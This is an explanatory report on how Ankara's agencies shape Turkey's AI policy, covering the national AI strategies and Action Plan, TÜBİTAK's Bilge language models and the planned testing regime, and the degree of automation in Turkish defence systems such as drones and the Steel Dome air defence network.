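# Ankara and Turkey's state and defence AI

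## Which bodies in Ankara run Turkey's AI policy, and what have they planned?

Ankara, Turkey's capital, is home to most of the bodies that set the country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They include the Presidency, the Ministry of Industry and Technology, a Cybersecurity Directorate under the President, and TÜBİTAK, the Scientific and Technological Research Council, which funds research and runs its own institutes. The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), which plans and buys Turkey's weapons, is also in Ankara, as are several of the state-linked companies that build AI into those weapons.

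Turkey's first national AI plan ran from 2021 to 2025. The second took effect on 18 August 2026 and runs to 2030. Between the two plans, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan closed one of the two bodies that had written the first and divided AI policy between a renamed directorate and a new one.

### Who answers to whom

In 2017, Turkish voters approved constitutional amendments that replaced parliamentary government with a presidential system and abolished the post of prime minister. The amendments took full effect in July 2018. The President appoints ministers and can create a ministry, abolish it or change its duties by decree, without a vote in parliament. Parliament can formally override a decree, because a statute prevails where the two conflict and a decree lapses once parliament legislates on the same subject. Petitioners quoted these provisions in a case before Turkey's Constitutional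 Court (Anayasa Mahkemesi).

An agency can therefore appear or vanish overnight, and in AI policy both have happened. The chains of command are short. As of late 2026 they look like this:

- The Ministry of Industry and Technology (in Turkish, Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı), under the minister Mehmet Fatih Kacır, has a General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence. TÜBİTAK, whose Artificial Intelligence Institute develops AI for the state, is affiliated with this ministry.
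- The Cybersecurity Directorate answers directly to the President. Its General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence handles AI inside government.
- SSB also answers directly to the President and deals with weapons.

### The first strategy and its missing results

The Digital Transformation Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) was Turkey's first national AI strategy. The Office, which worked directly under the President, prepared it with the Ministry of Industry and Technology, and they described it as "exploratory". They set six priorities: training experts and raising employment in AI; supporting research and start-ups; making good data and computing infrastructure easier to access; regulating in ways that help society adapt; cooperating internationally; and transforming institutions and the workforce. They listed 24 objectives and 119 measures under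 these priorities.

For the end of 2025 they set five targets with numbers:

- AI contributes 5% of gross domestic product (GDP).
- 50,000 people work in AI.
- Central and local government employ 1,000 people in AI.
- 10,000 people hold a graduate-level diploma in the field.
- Turkey ranks among the top 20 countries in international AI indices.

There is little evidence on whether Turkey reached its 2021 headline targets. The GDP target came with no method for deciding what counts as AI's contribution, so almost any answer would be arguable. Jobs and diplomas are easier to count, but Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, the Action Plan for 2026–2030, closes with a table of achievements to date that gives no figure for either. The Ministry instead lists AI lessons in the school curriculum, guidance on personal data, a stronger national computing infrastructure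 for researchers, new investment calls, and state support for more than 100 AI projects in three years. The project count is the only substantial figure in the table, and none of the 2021 headline targets concerned projects.

The ranking target is as loose as the GDP one, because it named no index and a country's rank can vary widely between indexes. The Ministry seems to have lost interest in such goals, since its summary of the main targets for 2030 contains neither a GDP share nor a ranking.

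The 2021 strategy separated government use of AI from everything else, and that division remains roughly the same today. The Digital Transformation Office, which no longer exists, was to coordinate AI projects in public bodies, while the Ministry was to look after industry through shared laboratories inside TÜBİTAK's Artificial Intelligence Institute.

### The end of the Digital Transformation Office

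Erdoğan closed the Office by Decree No. 183. Sayıştay (2025), the court of accounts that audits public bodies for parliament, found the Office's 2024 accounts accurate. The Office had 121 staff, including 41 experts and 26 analysts, under an acting head. It spent 707.8 million lira in 2024.

The Office was mainly an e-government agency, though it also had an AI strategy, and leading the use of AI in government was one of its thirteen duties. More than half of the 673 million lira it received in public transfers was for e-government: 200 million to keep the national gateway running and 180 million for projects in Northern Cyprus. Not much of its money can have gone to AI, though the accounts have no separate line for it.

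Sayıştay dates the closure to 28 March 2024, which is almost certainly a misprint for 2025. An office that shut in March 2024 would hardly have had a full year of spending to audit, or have carried 41.8 million lira of unspent money into 2025. Anayasa Mahkemesi (2025) also dates Decree No. 182, the decree immediately before the one that closed the office, to 26 March 2025. The strongest evidence is the Official Gazette issue number, which Sayıştay gives as 32855. Issue no. 32776 came out on 8 January 2025, and at one issue a day, no. 32855 falls on 28 March 2025.

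So the first strategy lost one of its two coordinators nine months before it ended. At the time, the Office still shared responsibility with the Presidency's Human Resources Office for training civil servants in AI, under the follow-up plan for the strategy's last two years, *Ulusal Yapay Zeka Stratejisi 2024 2025*.

### Two directorates since December 2025

Erdoğan signed the decrees that set up the present arrangement on 24 December 2025, and they took effect the next day.

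Decree No. 191 added "and Artificial Intelligence" to the name of the Ministry's General Directorate of National Technology and made the unit responsible for a national infrastructure of data centres and cloud computing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Decree No. 191 amending Certain Presidential Decrees*. Digital Watch's *New AI directorates signal Türkiye’s push for AI* also lists certification standards, support for start-ups and research, and the coordination of national AI governance among the unit's responsibilities.

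Decree No. 192, issued in December, expanded the Cybersecurity Directorate, which Erdoğan had created that January by Decree No. 177, with its own budget and its headquarters in Ankara. According to Marketing Türkiye's *Siber Güvenlik Başkanlığı kuruldu*, the directorate originally handled cybersecurity strategy, legislation, public awareness and support for domestic technology. Decree No. 192 added digital government and a new General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Decree No. 192 amending the Presidential Decree*, the new unit's duties are to draft rules for AI in the public sector, set quality standards for the data that public bodies feed into AI systems, build a common data space and coordinate AI projects across institutions.

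The division between the state's own AI and AI in the economy is less clear in the detail. The Cybersecurity Directorate's new unit also prepares "national policies, strategies and action plans" and aligns Turkish law with international rules, while the Ministry's unit coordinates national AI governance. These could easily be the same job. In practice, the Ministry coordinated the only national plan that has come out since. In that plan, it promises a chart of who decides, who carries out and who must be consulted for each action. The chart is meant to limit overlapping authority and duplicated work, which suggests that the government already has these problems.

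Opposition deputies challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in June 2025 on parts of Decree No. 177, including its list of new posts (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2025), and in February 2026 on the staffing article of Decree No. 191 (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2026). Neither ruling abolished the Ministry's general directorate or the Cybersecurity Directorate, and both bodies have named roles in the Action Plan of August 2026.

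### The Action Plan for 2026–2030

Erdoğan presented the plan at a summit in Istanbul on 13 June 2026, as Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches AI Action Plan with $10B investment pledge* (2026) reported. It gained official force two months later through Presidential Circular No. 2026/9, which the law firm Moroğlu Arseven summarises in *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*. The Ministry held workshops with nearly 500 professionals beforehand and collected more than 2,200 proposals from the public.

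The plan has four axes with four actions each. The English names below are loose translations.

| Axis | Its four actions | One of its targets |
|---|---|---|
| *Fark et* (notice) | AI literacy for the public; training of specialists; data sharing; a legal and ethical framework | 5 million people complete the literacy programme within 24 months |
| *İstifade et* (make use) | Computing capacity; access to AI chips for researchers and small firms; AI in public bodies; pilots in industry, energy and health | At least 30 pilots in 10 ministries within 12 months |
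| *Üret* (produce) | "Growth zones" for data centres; two funds; AI models for export; robotics | Three growth zones in operation by the end of 2028 |
| *Yönet* (govern) | Foreign investment; diplomacy; joint projects with the region; safety testing | Cooperation agreements with five countries by the end of 2027 |

The Ministry places a National AI Board at the top, chaired by the President and made up of the relevant ministries and agencies. The Board is to approve priorities and yearly implementation plans, settle disputes between institutions, steer large public investments and publish an annual policy letter. The Ministry's general directorate serves as its secretariat. A Programme Office in the same directorate, below the Board, drafts the yearly plans and tracks their progress, with the Cybersecurity Directorate's public AI unit taking part. A separate Ethics Board writes principles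 and guidance.

Under this design, the Ministry holds most of the power below the President. It leads or co-leads the large majority of the actions, while the Cybersecurity Directorate leads on AI in public bodies.

**Computing and money.** The best-known target is at least 1 gigawatt (GW) of installed data-centre power by 2030, backed by at least $10 billion of mostly private investment. The Ministry also wants contracts for 10 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity a year, more than the 8.76 terawatt-hours that 1 GW would use running at full power all year. The 10 terawatt-hour target is also hard to reconcile with another rule in the same action, which requires only 60% of the contracted electricity to be low-carbon. Perhaps the Ministry expects to end up well above 1 GW.

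The plan's targets for sharing out computing time are inconsistent. They are measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models. In the plan's overview, a programme called "GPUs for everyone" offers 10 million GPU-hours a year, but in the detailed action the same programme starts at 2 million and reaches 20 million by the end of 2028. A different action reserves another 10 million a year for pilot use of Turkish AI models, which may be the source of the overview's figure.

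These amounts are small compared with the gigawatt of AI data centres that the government hopes to attract, mainly from commercial investors. A chip that runs without a break delivers 8,760 GPU-hours a year, so about 1,140 chips could supply 10 million GPU-hours in a year, and about 2,280 could supply 20 million. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt would power half a million chips or more. Start-ups, small firms and university researchers would therefore share less than half a percent of that capacity, though this could still matter a good deal to a research group with no chips at all.

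The Ministry of Industry and Technology plans a research fund of at least 10 billion lira and a growth fund of 15 billion lira for start-ups, and it wants two lira of private capital for every lira of public money. It also aims to reserve at least 2% of the state's investment budget for AI. The Ministry says the budget framework of every action is clear, but it leaves each action's estimated cost and source of funding to yearly implementation plans.

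As of late 2026, the two general directorates exist by decree, and a circular has put the plan into force. Some of the groundwork is older than the plan: TÜBİTAK's shared computing infrastructure for researchers, Turkey's access to European supercomputers through the EuroHPC partnership, and the calls for data-centre investment under HIT-30, a state incentive programme for high technology.

Nearly everything else is still only promised. The Ministry says the Board, the Programme Office and the Ethics Board will operate in the future, and the growth zones, the funds and the gigawatt are also still to come. It is too early to fault anyone for this, because the shortest deadlines in the plan are six months. These include the deadlines for a national computing strategy and the first call for GPU time. Counted from 18 August 2026, they fall in February 2027.

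The better test comes later that year, when the first progress report is due. The Ministry has committed to releasing it within 12 months of publication and to including an independent assessment in every report. It has also promised a starting value for every indicator and a public portal showing each action's budget, timetable and status (green, yellow or red). These measures would have made the first strategy much easier to judge, and a progress report that appears on time with real numbers would in itself be an improvement.

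The plan comes from Ankara, but the government has promoted it in Istanbul. Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz previewed it there on 5 June 2026 (Daily Sabah, 2026), eight days before Erdoğan presented it in the same city. Action 13, on foreign investment, makes Istanbul Turkey's international showcase for AI and its city of "investment diplomacy", the base for global events, investor meetings and demonstration days. The growth zones and regional centres are supposed to spread computing and production across the country. Action 13 gives Ankara no special role.

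## Who builds the state's AI models, and who checks AI systems under what rules?

The Turkish state builds its own language models at TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, the research council's centre for information technology and information security, which includes the Artificial Intelligence Institute (Yapay Zekâ Enstitüsü, or YZE). Under the Action Plan, the Institute will also help test other organisations' AI systems before they go into use. Most of the rules for that testing do not exist yet, and existing binding law mainly covers personal data.

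### The Artificial Intelligence Institute

The Institute was founded around 2020. According to TÜBİTAK's *Artificial Intelligence Institute*, it was the first of the council's institutes to work on an emerging technology across all sectors. Its stated aim is to develop core AI technologies and get them into industrial use quickly.

The Institute's research departments work together through themed "competence centres". A ministry or company with a problem is supposed to approach the relevant centre, which assembles researchers from several departments. TÜBİTAK calls this cooperation "pre-competitive", meaning partners work on shared problems before any of them has a product to sell. The Institute also runs an "ecosystem call" meant to train researchers, develop AI that industry needs and support start-ups.

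BİLGEM's main campus is at Gebze, an industrial town near Istanbul, though the centre also has units in Ankara. TÜBİTAK's description of the Institute gives no address for its researchers, so it is unclear how many work in Ankara.

BİLGEM, the research centre that houses the Institute, also has a Cyber Security Institute, which already does penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and looks for software flaws for clients that include military bodies. BİLGEM also supplies the armed forces and makes MILSEC-4, an encrypted communications terminal that it can sell only under a licence from the Ministry of National Defence.

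### Bilge

Erdoğan announced Bilge, BİLGEM's family of Turkish large language models, at the launch of the Action Plan on 13 June 2026. A large language model learns from large amounts of text and can then write, translate and answer questions. Kacır, the industry minister, talked with Bilge and said it would serve as the President's personal AI assistant from then on. That evening Haberler's *TÜBİTAK, Türkçe dil modeli altyapısı "Bilge"nin henüz genel kullanıma açılmadığını bildirdi* (2026) reported TÜBİTAK's clarification that the model was not yet open for general use.

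Bilge is due for public release at noon on 11 December 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak*. Euronews' *TÜBİTAK'ın Türkçe yapay zeka modeli Bilge için geri sayım* (2026) gives the same date. Most of the technical information about Bilge comes from the report by Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, and that report relies on BİLGEM.

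The family has five models. Their size is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The last column is the parameter count multiplied by two bytes, before any compression.

| Model | Purpose | Trained from scratch? | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Base model for limited hardware | Yes | About 2 gigabytes |
| 9 billion parameters | Base model, for example for assistants that answer from an institution's own documents | Yes | About 18 gigabytes |
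| 27 billion parameters | Following users' instructions | Not stated | About 54 gigabytes |
| 27 billion parameters | Translation between Turkish and English | Not stated | About 54 gigabytes |
| Embedding model, size not stated | Turning text into lists of numbers, so that a search finds passages with similar meaning | Not stated | Unknown |

Özay's (2026) headline is *Sıfırdan eğitildi* ("Trained from scratch"), but as far as BİLGEM has said, that is true of only two of the five models. Anadolu Ajansı says that the centre trained the two smaller ones from scratch, but only that it "developed" the two larger ones. The difference in wording may mean nothing, or it may mean that BİLGEM further trained somebody else's open model, which is common, cheaper and respectable. But the government presents Bilge as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the case for that is weaker if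 the two most capable models are based on a foreign one. The model documentation should settle the matter if BİLGEM publishes it with the release.

BİLGEM gathered about one trillion words of raw Turkish text from books, newspapers, official documents and the internet. That is plenty for a model with 9 billion parameters, at more than 100 words per parameter, but developers usually discard a good part of such raw text as duplicates or junk before training.

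Anadolu also reports that Bilge processes Turkish at almost half the cost, but does not say what it is being compared with. The claim is plausible. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and computing costs rise with the number of tokens. Turkish builds long words out of suffixes, such as *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"). A model whose token vocabulary comes mostly from English text tends to split such words into many tokens, while one designed for Turkish can use fewer.

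There is much less evidence on quality. BİLGEM has published a test of cultural translation from English into Turkish, in which Bilge came first of four models. In the example on its website, Bilge translated "rice pudding" as *sütlaç*, the name of the Turkish dessert, while other models produced literal phrases such as *pirinçli puding*. This is a real skill, and a developer in Ankara or Gebze has more reason to work on it than one in California. But this is a single test, run by the developer, against three competitors that Anadolu does not name.

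BİLGE's score is uncertain. In June, Haberler's *Yerli dil modeli BİLGE, Türkçe odaklı vitrine çıkıyor* (2026) reported 44.44 out of 50, or 89%. Anadolu later reported about 44 out of 100. If these are the same result, one of the scales is wrong. Anadolu's figure comes from BİLGEM's published results and is probably right, in which case the June report made the score look twice as high as it was.

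None of this shows how Bilge compares with current open models. Independent researchers can make that comparison as soon as they can download it. *TurkBench* (2026) provides a test of 8,151 items in 21 subtasks, written for Turkish instead of adapted from existing datasets, and a public site that scores submitted models automatically. The test covers following open-ended instructions, safety, and fine points of grammar and vocabulary.

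**Access and licence.** Users will choose a model on the Bilge website, accept the licence and install the model on their own machines. Nothing they type will go back to TÜBİTAK, which will not run a chat service for the public. TÜBİTAK BİLGEM says its mission is to supply core technology and it prefers to leave applications to companies, public bodies and independent developers, though the President's assistant seems to be an exception. Anadolu's examples of possible uses include a public body answering questions about regulations, a bank examining financial reports and a hospital summarising clinical notes.

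Neither BİLGEM nor Anadolu had named Bilge's licence by early December. The licence will determine whether companies may sell products built on the model, whether researchers may publish altered versions, and whether defence firms may use it. BILGEM AI, BİLGEM's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed four public datasets before it listed any models. They include an expanded Turkish Wikipedia and a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

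### The universities

Developers can also adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. *Building a Turkish Large Language Model via Continual Pre-Training and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation*, by Bayar, Ege and colleagues, introduced a Turkish model, MODA, built this way. One of the researchers, Ramazan Gökberk Cinbiş, works at Middle East Technical University (METU) in Ankara. The researchers start from the premise that existing models handle Turkish word structure, flexible word order and formal registers badly, partly because Turkish makes up so little of their training data.

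The method has two main steps. In continual pre-training, developers take an already trained model and train it further to predict the next token in Turkish text. The model keeps most of what it learned earlier and gets better at Turkish. Developers then use parameter-efficient adaptation to fit it to particular uses, leaving nearly all of its parameters unchanged.

LoRA, the most common technique of this type, can greatly reduce the number of parameters developers have to train. They leave a large table of parameters unchanged and train two thin ones whose product they add to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. A university group can afford to train that many, but it gives up control over the foundation model, since the original developer chose the data and wrote the licence.

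Other Ankara universities have worked on narrower problems. Researchers at Hacettepe built TasvirEt, a set of Turkish photo captions for training and testing systems that describe images. Bilkent's best-known tie to the defence industry is AB MikroNano, a company it set up with ASELSAN, the Ankara defence electronics company, to make gallium nitride chips, which are useful in radar.

People are probably the more important link between the universities and the state. BİLGEM employs engineering students part-time from their third year and can move them into full-time posts when they graduate. For applicants with less than three years' experience, TÜBİTAK uses a formula:

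grade average + (10,000 ÷ rank in the national university entrance exam) + any bonus for competition prizes ≥ 3.20

An applicant who ranked 50,000th in the exam gets 0.2 points for it and needs a grade average of 3.00. One who ranked 3,125th or better reaches the threshold whatever their grades, but must still meet the language and other requirements. The rule gives a lot of weight to an exam taken at 18, which favours graduates of the universities that admit the top scorers, such as METU and Bilkent.

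### What is law and what is advice

Turkey had no general AI law when the Action Plan came out. The most relevant binding statute is the personal data protection law, No. 6698. Both the law and the authority that enforces it are known by the Turkish abbreviation KVKK, and the authority can impose fines. The law applies to any AI system that processes personal data, and it gives people a right to object when a purely automated analysis produces a result against them. It covers a bank's credit model, for example, but not a system that handles no personal data, even a dangerous one.

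KVKK's publications on AI are advice. In 2021 the authority issued recommendations for developers, service providers and decision-makers, including a privacy impact assessment for high-risk projects. In November 2025 it added a guide to generative AI in 15 questions. KVKK cannot fine a company just for ignoring a recommendation, but it can fine one for breaking the law that the recommendation explains.

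Proposals to regulate AI have been before parliament since 2024. A short bill from June 2024 would have set general principles such as safety, transparency and fairness, required operators to register high-risk systems and put them through a conformity assessment, and allowed fines of up to 35 million lira or 7% of annual turnover. It resembled a very condensed version of the European Union's AI Act. A much narrower proposal from November 2026 would require labels on AI-made content, which would do nothing about a faulty medical or welfare system.

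Parliament also set up a research commission on AI. Such commissions gather evidence and make non-binding recommendations. This one had some influence, since Kacır lists its report among the documents the Ministry used to prepare the Action Plan.

The Action Plan falls somewhere between law and advice. The circular behind it instructs public bodies, so ministries have to take it seriously, but private companies have no new duty enforceable in court until parliament passes a law or a regulator with existing powers writes the plan's requirements into its own rules.

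### Graded duties and testing

Action 4 of the plan covers the legal and ethical framework. Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, which leads this action together with the Cybersecurity Directorate, says the framework will take account of the EU's risk-based approach. What an operator has to do will depend on how much harm a system could cause:

- For a low-risk system, it completes a simple checklist.
- For a medium-risk system, it writes a short algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom the system might harm and how to prevent it.
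- For a high-impact system, it writes an extended assessment, publishes a summary "model card" and gives the supervising authorities a detailed technical file.

A model card is a brief public document in which developers normally describe what a model is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and where it fails.

The plan defines a high-impact system as one that can directly affect people's health, safety, basic rights or welfare. The Ministry says the definition will cover health, education, employment, social assistance, credit scoring, biometric recognition, policing and justice, and applications that directly affect children or vulnerable groups.

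The first deadline covers only some of the systems subject to the duties. Within 12 months, the Ministry wants impact assessments and model cards for all newly introduced high-impact systems in the public sector. The target excludes private systems and those already running in ministries. Starting with new public systems is reasonable, because the state can give orders to its own agencies and it is easier to document a system while building it than years later. But the Ministry could meet the target in full while a welfare or policing system that went live in 2025 kept running without an assessment.

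The National AI Ethics Board will bring together public bodies, companies, academics and civil society. It will write practical guides on subjects such as bias, explainability and human oversight. It will also receive complaints from citizens, assess them within fixed periods and pass them on. It will have no power to inspect or punish. The Ministry leaves both to each sector's regulators, so the outcome of a complaint will depend on which regulator receives it. Banking has a strong regulator, but in education or employment it is less obvious who would act on a complaint about an algorithm.

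Action 16 adds safety testing and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The Ministry wants sandboxes in at least five priority sectors. High-impact systems will have to go through a technical assessment of safety and performance before they go live and again at every major update. The Cybersecurity Directorate will coordinate these assessments with the Artificial Intelligence Institute, using existing facilities that the government intends to strengthen. The state also has to write the common test methods and certification standards, and if these are too lenient, the compulsory assessments will achieve little.

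Retesting after major updates is a good feature because AI systems change often, and a hospital may learn little about the version it is running from a certificate for last year's. But someone will have to define "major", and developers will have an incentive to call their updates minor.

### The Institute as builder and tester

The Ministry promises "independent" safety assessment as one of the plan's building blocks, but assigns part of the work to an institute inside the centre that builds Bilge.

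The hospital in Anadolu's example, which installs Bilge to summarise clinical notes, would need an extended impact assessment, a model card and a technical test before the system went live, because health is on the high-impact list. If the test found that the summaries left out drug allergies, the Institute would have to help report a defect in its own parent organisation's best-known product, which is also supposed to be the President's assistant. A competing Turkish company would worry about having to give technical details of its product to an organisation that offers a free alternative.

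There are decent arguments for the arrangement. Turkey has a limited number of people who can examine a large language model in detail, and many of them are likely to work at places like BİLGEM. People who have built a model tend to know where to look for its faults. The Cybersecurity Directorate, which coordinates the tests, is outside both TÜBİTAK and the Ministry, so the Institute would not be judging alone. BİLGEM also gives its models away and has less money at stake than a commercial developer.

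These arguments justify using the Institute's staff, but not letting it assess Bilge. The Directorate could send Bilge and anything built on it to an outside laboratory or a university team, and could publish the test results for every system so that outsiders could see whether BİLGEM's products were judged more leniently. Such a rule would fit naturally in the Ministry's promised chart of responsibilities, which will list technical assessment as a separate role.

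Political pressure may be a bigger problem than commercial pressure. The Ministry wants the state to be the first customer for Turkish AI and wants to export Turkish models. The same government would then be developing models, buying them, promoting them abroad and certifying them as safe. Both the Directorate and the Ministry answer to the President, and an official who delays a flagship project has little protection.

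### Weapons and the high-impact list

The list of high-impact uses does not include weapons, though they clearly belong there under the general definition, since few systems affect people's health and safety more directly than one that helps to choose targets. Officials are likely to work from the list rather than the definition.

Defence also appears in the plan under Action 3, on data, where the Ministry says that highly sensitive sectors "such as health and defence" will have separate regimes for data access, security and compliance. This sentence is part of a programme for sharing data and supporting companies, so it may not have been meant as a general exemption for weapons. Health will have a separate regime and is also on the high-impact list, so a sector can have both. Defence has only the promise of a separate regime, and the Ministry does not say what that regime will contain or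 commit to publishing it.

This is not unusual. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Such exclusions also have practical reasons. A public model card for a targeting system would help an enemy defeat it, and a civilian ethics board is poorly placed to judge a missile seeker. Armed forces also have their own acceptance tests, which can be strict.

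Oddly, though, face recognition in a police camera would need an impact assessment and a public summary because policing is on the list, while similar software in a military drone might need neither. The Ministry's robotics programme lists defence first among the fields it wants to develop, and it counts Turkey's experience in the defence industry as one of the country's main advantages in AI. The plan therefore promotes military AI without specifying who outside the defence establishment would check it.

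## What do Ankara's defence companies automate, and what is left to the operator?

The Action Plan names no outside checker, so a lot depends on SSB, which orders the weapons. The companies it buys from automate much of the flying, driving, watching and tracking. In most of their systems, a person still seems to choose the target and fire. Air defence is the most likely exception, because a crew may have only seconds to act. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and it covers range and payload much better than what the software may do alone.

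### How SSB steers the companies

The Defence Industry Executive Committee, chaired by the President, makes the major decisions, and SSB carries them out. For example, according to SSB's *National Competence Initiative*, the committee approved a staff training scheme on 6 August 2024, and SSB coordinates it. The committee approved Steel Dome, Turkey's national air defence network, on the same day.

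SSB exerts its influence mainly through contracts. It writes the requirements, chooses the supplier and oversees acceptance, so it could require that a weapon never fire without an operator's command, or leave this unspecified.

The state also influences the companies through ownership. The Turkish Armed Forces Foundation owns about 74% of ASELSAN, the defence electronics company, and nearly all of HAVELSAN, which specialises in software. It also owns about 54% of Turkish Aerospace (in Turkish, TUSAŞ), and SSB owns almost all the rest. SSB is therefore both a customer and part-owner of the company that makes the ANKA drone, which creates a potential conflict of interest when it has to decide whether the drone is good enough.

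SSB is also improving its information about suppliers. Defence Turkey's *Contract Signed Between the Secretariat of Defence Industries and BİTES Defence* (2025) describes a new version of SSB's database of companies' finances, staff, production capacity and test facilities.

### SAYZEK and the other AI programmes

SSB's best-known AI programme, SAYZEK (the Defence Industry Artificial Intelligence Talent Cluster), is meant to build a skilled workforce. Daily Sabah (2025), a pro-government newspaper, presented it as part of a national strategy called "AI for Defense", which SSB promoted at that year's IDEF arms fair.

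Sakarya University's *Artificial Intelligence Academic Thesis Program (SAYZEKATP)* (2025) describes a branch of SAYZEK in which final-year undergraduates and master's students can apply to do their project or thesis on AI for the defence industry. SSB runs the scheme with the Council of Higher Education and took the first applications in 2024–2025.

SSB also has an AI school for industry staff, experts from public bodies and its own procurement officials. Training the procurement officials may matter most, because a buyer who cannot tell a tracking algorithm from a targeting algorithm will have trouble writing a contract that allows one and forbids the other.

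Less is public about the research itself. Daily Sabah reported that nine research projects using AI were to continue under SSB's programme for 2026. SSB names two relevant projects on its website: Toraman, for joint swarm capability, and HIZIR-NET, an AI-supported system that gives emergency services a picture of a disaster area.

### The ALFA exercise

ALFA-2026 was Turkey's first exercise for AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems. SSB asked industry for products and ideas on 9 January 2026 and scheduled the exercise for 5–9 October. SSB's *ALFA-2026 Yapay Zekâ, Kuantum ve Otonom Sistemler Tatbikatı Bilgi İstek Dokümanı* (2026) contains five scenarios and leaves a sixth slot for companies' own proposals:

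- **One control station.** Air, ground and sea vehicles from different makers work through a single ground station. It uses a NATO standard, STANAG 4817, and sends a shared picture of the operation to NATO centres in real time.
- **Buildings and tunnels.** Robots map an enclosed space without satellite navigation. They have to build the map and work out their own position on it at the same time.
- **Swarms.** Groups of the same or different vehicles carry out a mission together. SSB left the mission to be worked out from the companies' answers.
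- **Undersea infrastructure.** Vehicles and sensors protect cables, pipelines and offshore platforms.
- **Quantum keys.** Drones in a swarm exchange encryption keys over laser links, using quantum effects that make eavesdropping detectable.

SSB has high hopes for the last of these, describing the laser links as impossible to detect and the resulting network as impossible to break. A narrow laser beam is harder to intercept than a radio signal, and quantum key distribution can in principle protect the exchange of keys. But an attacker can still target the drone, its software or the ground station.

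SSB promised the companies no contract and made them cover their own costs. They also needed its written permission to brief outsiders or issue press statements about the request. The exercise let them test equipment in field conditions, but outsiders will probably learn only what SSB wants to release, which may not include how often the robots got lost. SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, spoke at ALFA on 8 October, and Haberler's *Savunma Sanayii Başkanı Görgün, ALFA 2026'da konuştu* (2026) led with his remark about the quality of Turkey's contribution to NATO.

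It is unclear whether any public SSB rule requires a person to approve an attack. The ALFA scenarios include no such rule, but none requires a company to fire at a target, so the omission is weak evidence that there is no rule. Such a requirement could also be in weapons contracts or in the armed forces' rules of engagement, which are normally secret.

### What "autonomous" can mean

Software can take over at least five functions of a weapon system: navigation, detection, tracking, choice of target and firing. Companies and journalists use the word "autonomous" for any of them.

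Daily Sabah's *50 nations gather as Türkiye projects strategic reach at EFES 2026* (2026), for example, describes "autonomous drone swarms" as central to a live-fire exercise near Izmir. The phrase could cover drones that keep formation without a pilot or drones that divide targets among themselves and attack. FNSS and Roketsan, two more Ankara companies, have unveiled a laser weapon vehicle. FNSS claims autonomous capabilities for both the vehicle and its weapons, according to Sauer (2026), in *FNSS and Roketsan unveil optionally-manned Alper-Kaplan laser and EW vehicle*. For the laser, this could mean that software keeps the beam on a drone that an operator has picked, or that software also picks the drone.

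Automated flight is a different problem from automated targeting. Many times a second, an autopilot can measure how far the aircraft's position, speed and attitude are from known, intended values, and it moves the controls to reduce the difference. Targeting software has to classify objects, for instance whether a pickup truck carries fighters or a family, and often no sensor can provide the answer. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on facts the image doesn't show, such as who else is nearby and what the attack would achieve.

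A drone can take off, fly for a day and land by itself while its crew makes every targeting decision. A soldier could also steer a vehicle by hand while its gun selects targets automatically.

### ASELSAN: sensors, air defence and unmanned vehicles

Other companies' drones carry ASELSAN's camera turrets. The turret keeps the picture steady, measures distance with a laser and can automatically follow an object once an operator has chosen and marked it. In ASELSAN's remotely operated gun mounts, software similarly tracks the target and corrects the aim, while a gunner at a screen fires. These descriptions come from the company, though Turkish forces have used both kinds of equipment in combat.

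Air defence is more automated. ASELSAN's command systems work out which reports from different radars refer to the same aircraft and combine them into a single air picture. They then rank the threats and propose a weapon for each, a process engineers call threat evaluation and weapon assignment. An officer still has to approve the proposal before anything is fired, but an officer facing twenty incoming drones may have little basis for rejecting the computer's ranking and may approve whatever is at the top.

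Steel Dome extends this to the whole country. It links radars, electronic warfare equipment, guns such as ASELSAN's KORKUT and missiles of different ranges. When the committee approved the project, Görgün said the network would present the common air picture to decision-makers with the support of AI. This government description has people making the final decisions, but it doesn't settle what happens at the shortest ranges. ASELSAN gives KORKUT an effective range of about 4 kilometres, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers that in 16 seconds. Navies often give their close-in guns an automatic mode for this reason. A person then decides in advance, by switching the mode on and setting limits on where the gun may fire and at which targets.

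ASELSAN delivered 47 vehicles for Steel Dome in August 2025. Its chief executive, Ahmet Akyol, told Fiorenza (2026) in *Aselsan sees Steel Dome evolving into broader nationwide air defence architecture* that he expects the deployment of launchers, radars and command posts across Turkey to keep expanding. He said in Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN Genel Müdürü Akyol* that more than half of the company's exports in 2025 went to countries aligned with NATO.

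There is little evidence of how well these systems perform. ASELSAN's equipment took part in the scenarios of the EFES 2026 exercise, according to the company's account in Chomsky (2026), *Aselsan highlights field-proven air defence, electronic warfare and command systems*. European Security & Defence's *ASELSAN at EFES 2026 Exercise* (2026) also calls the systems "field-proven", in what reads like company copy. Taking part shows that the equipment works well enough to demonstrate to foreign guests, but not how a national network would perform against a large mixed attack of drones and missiles. An independent count of hits and misses would be much stronger evidence.

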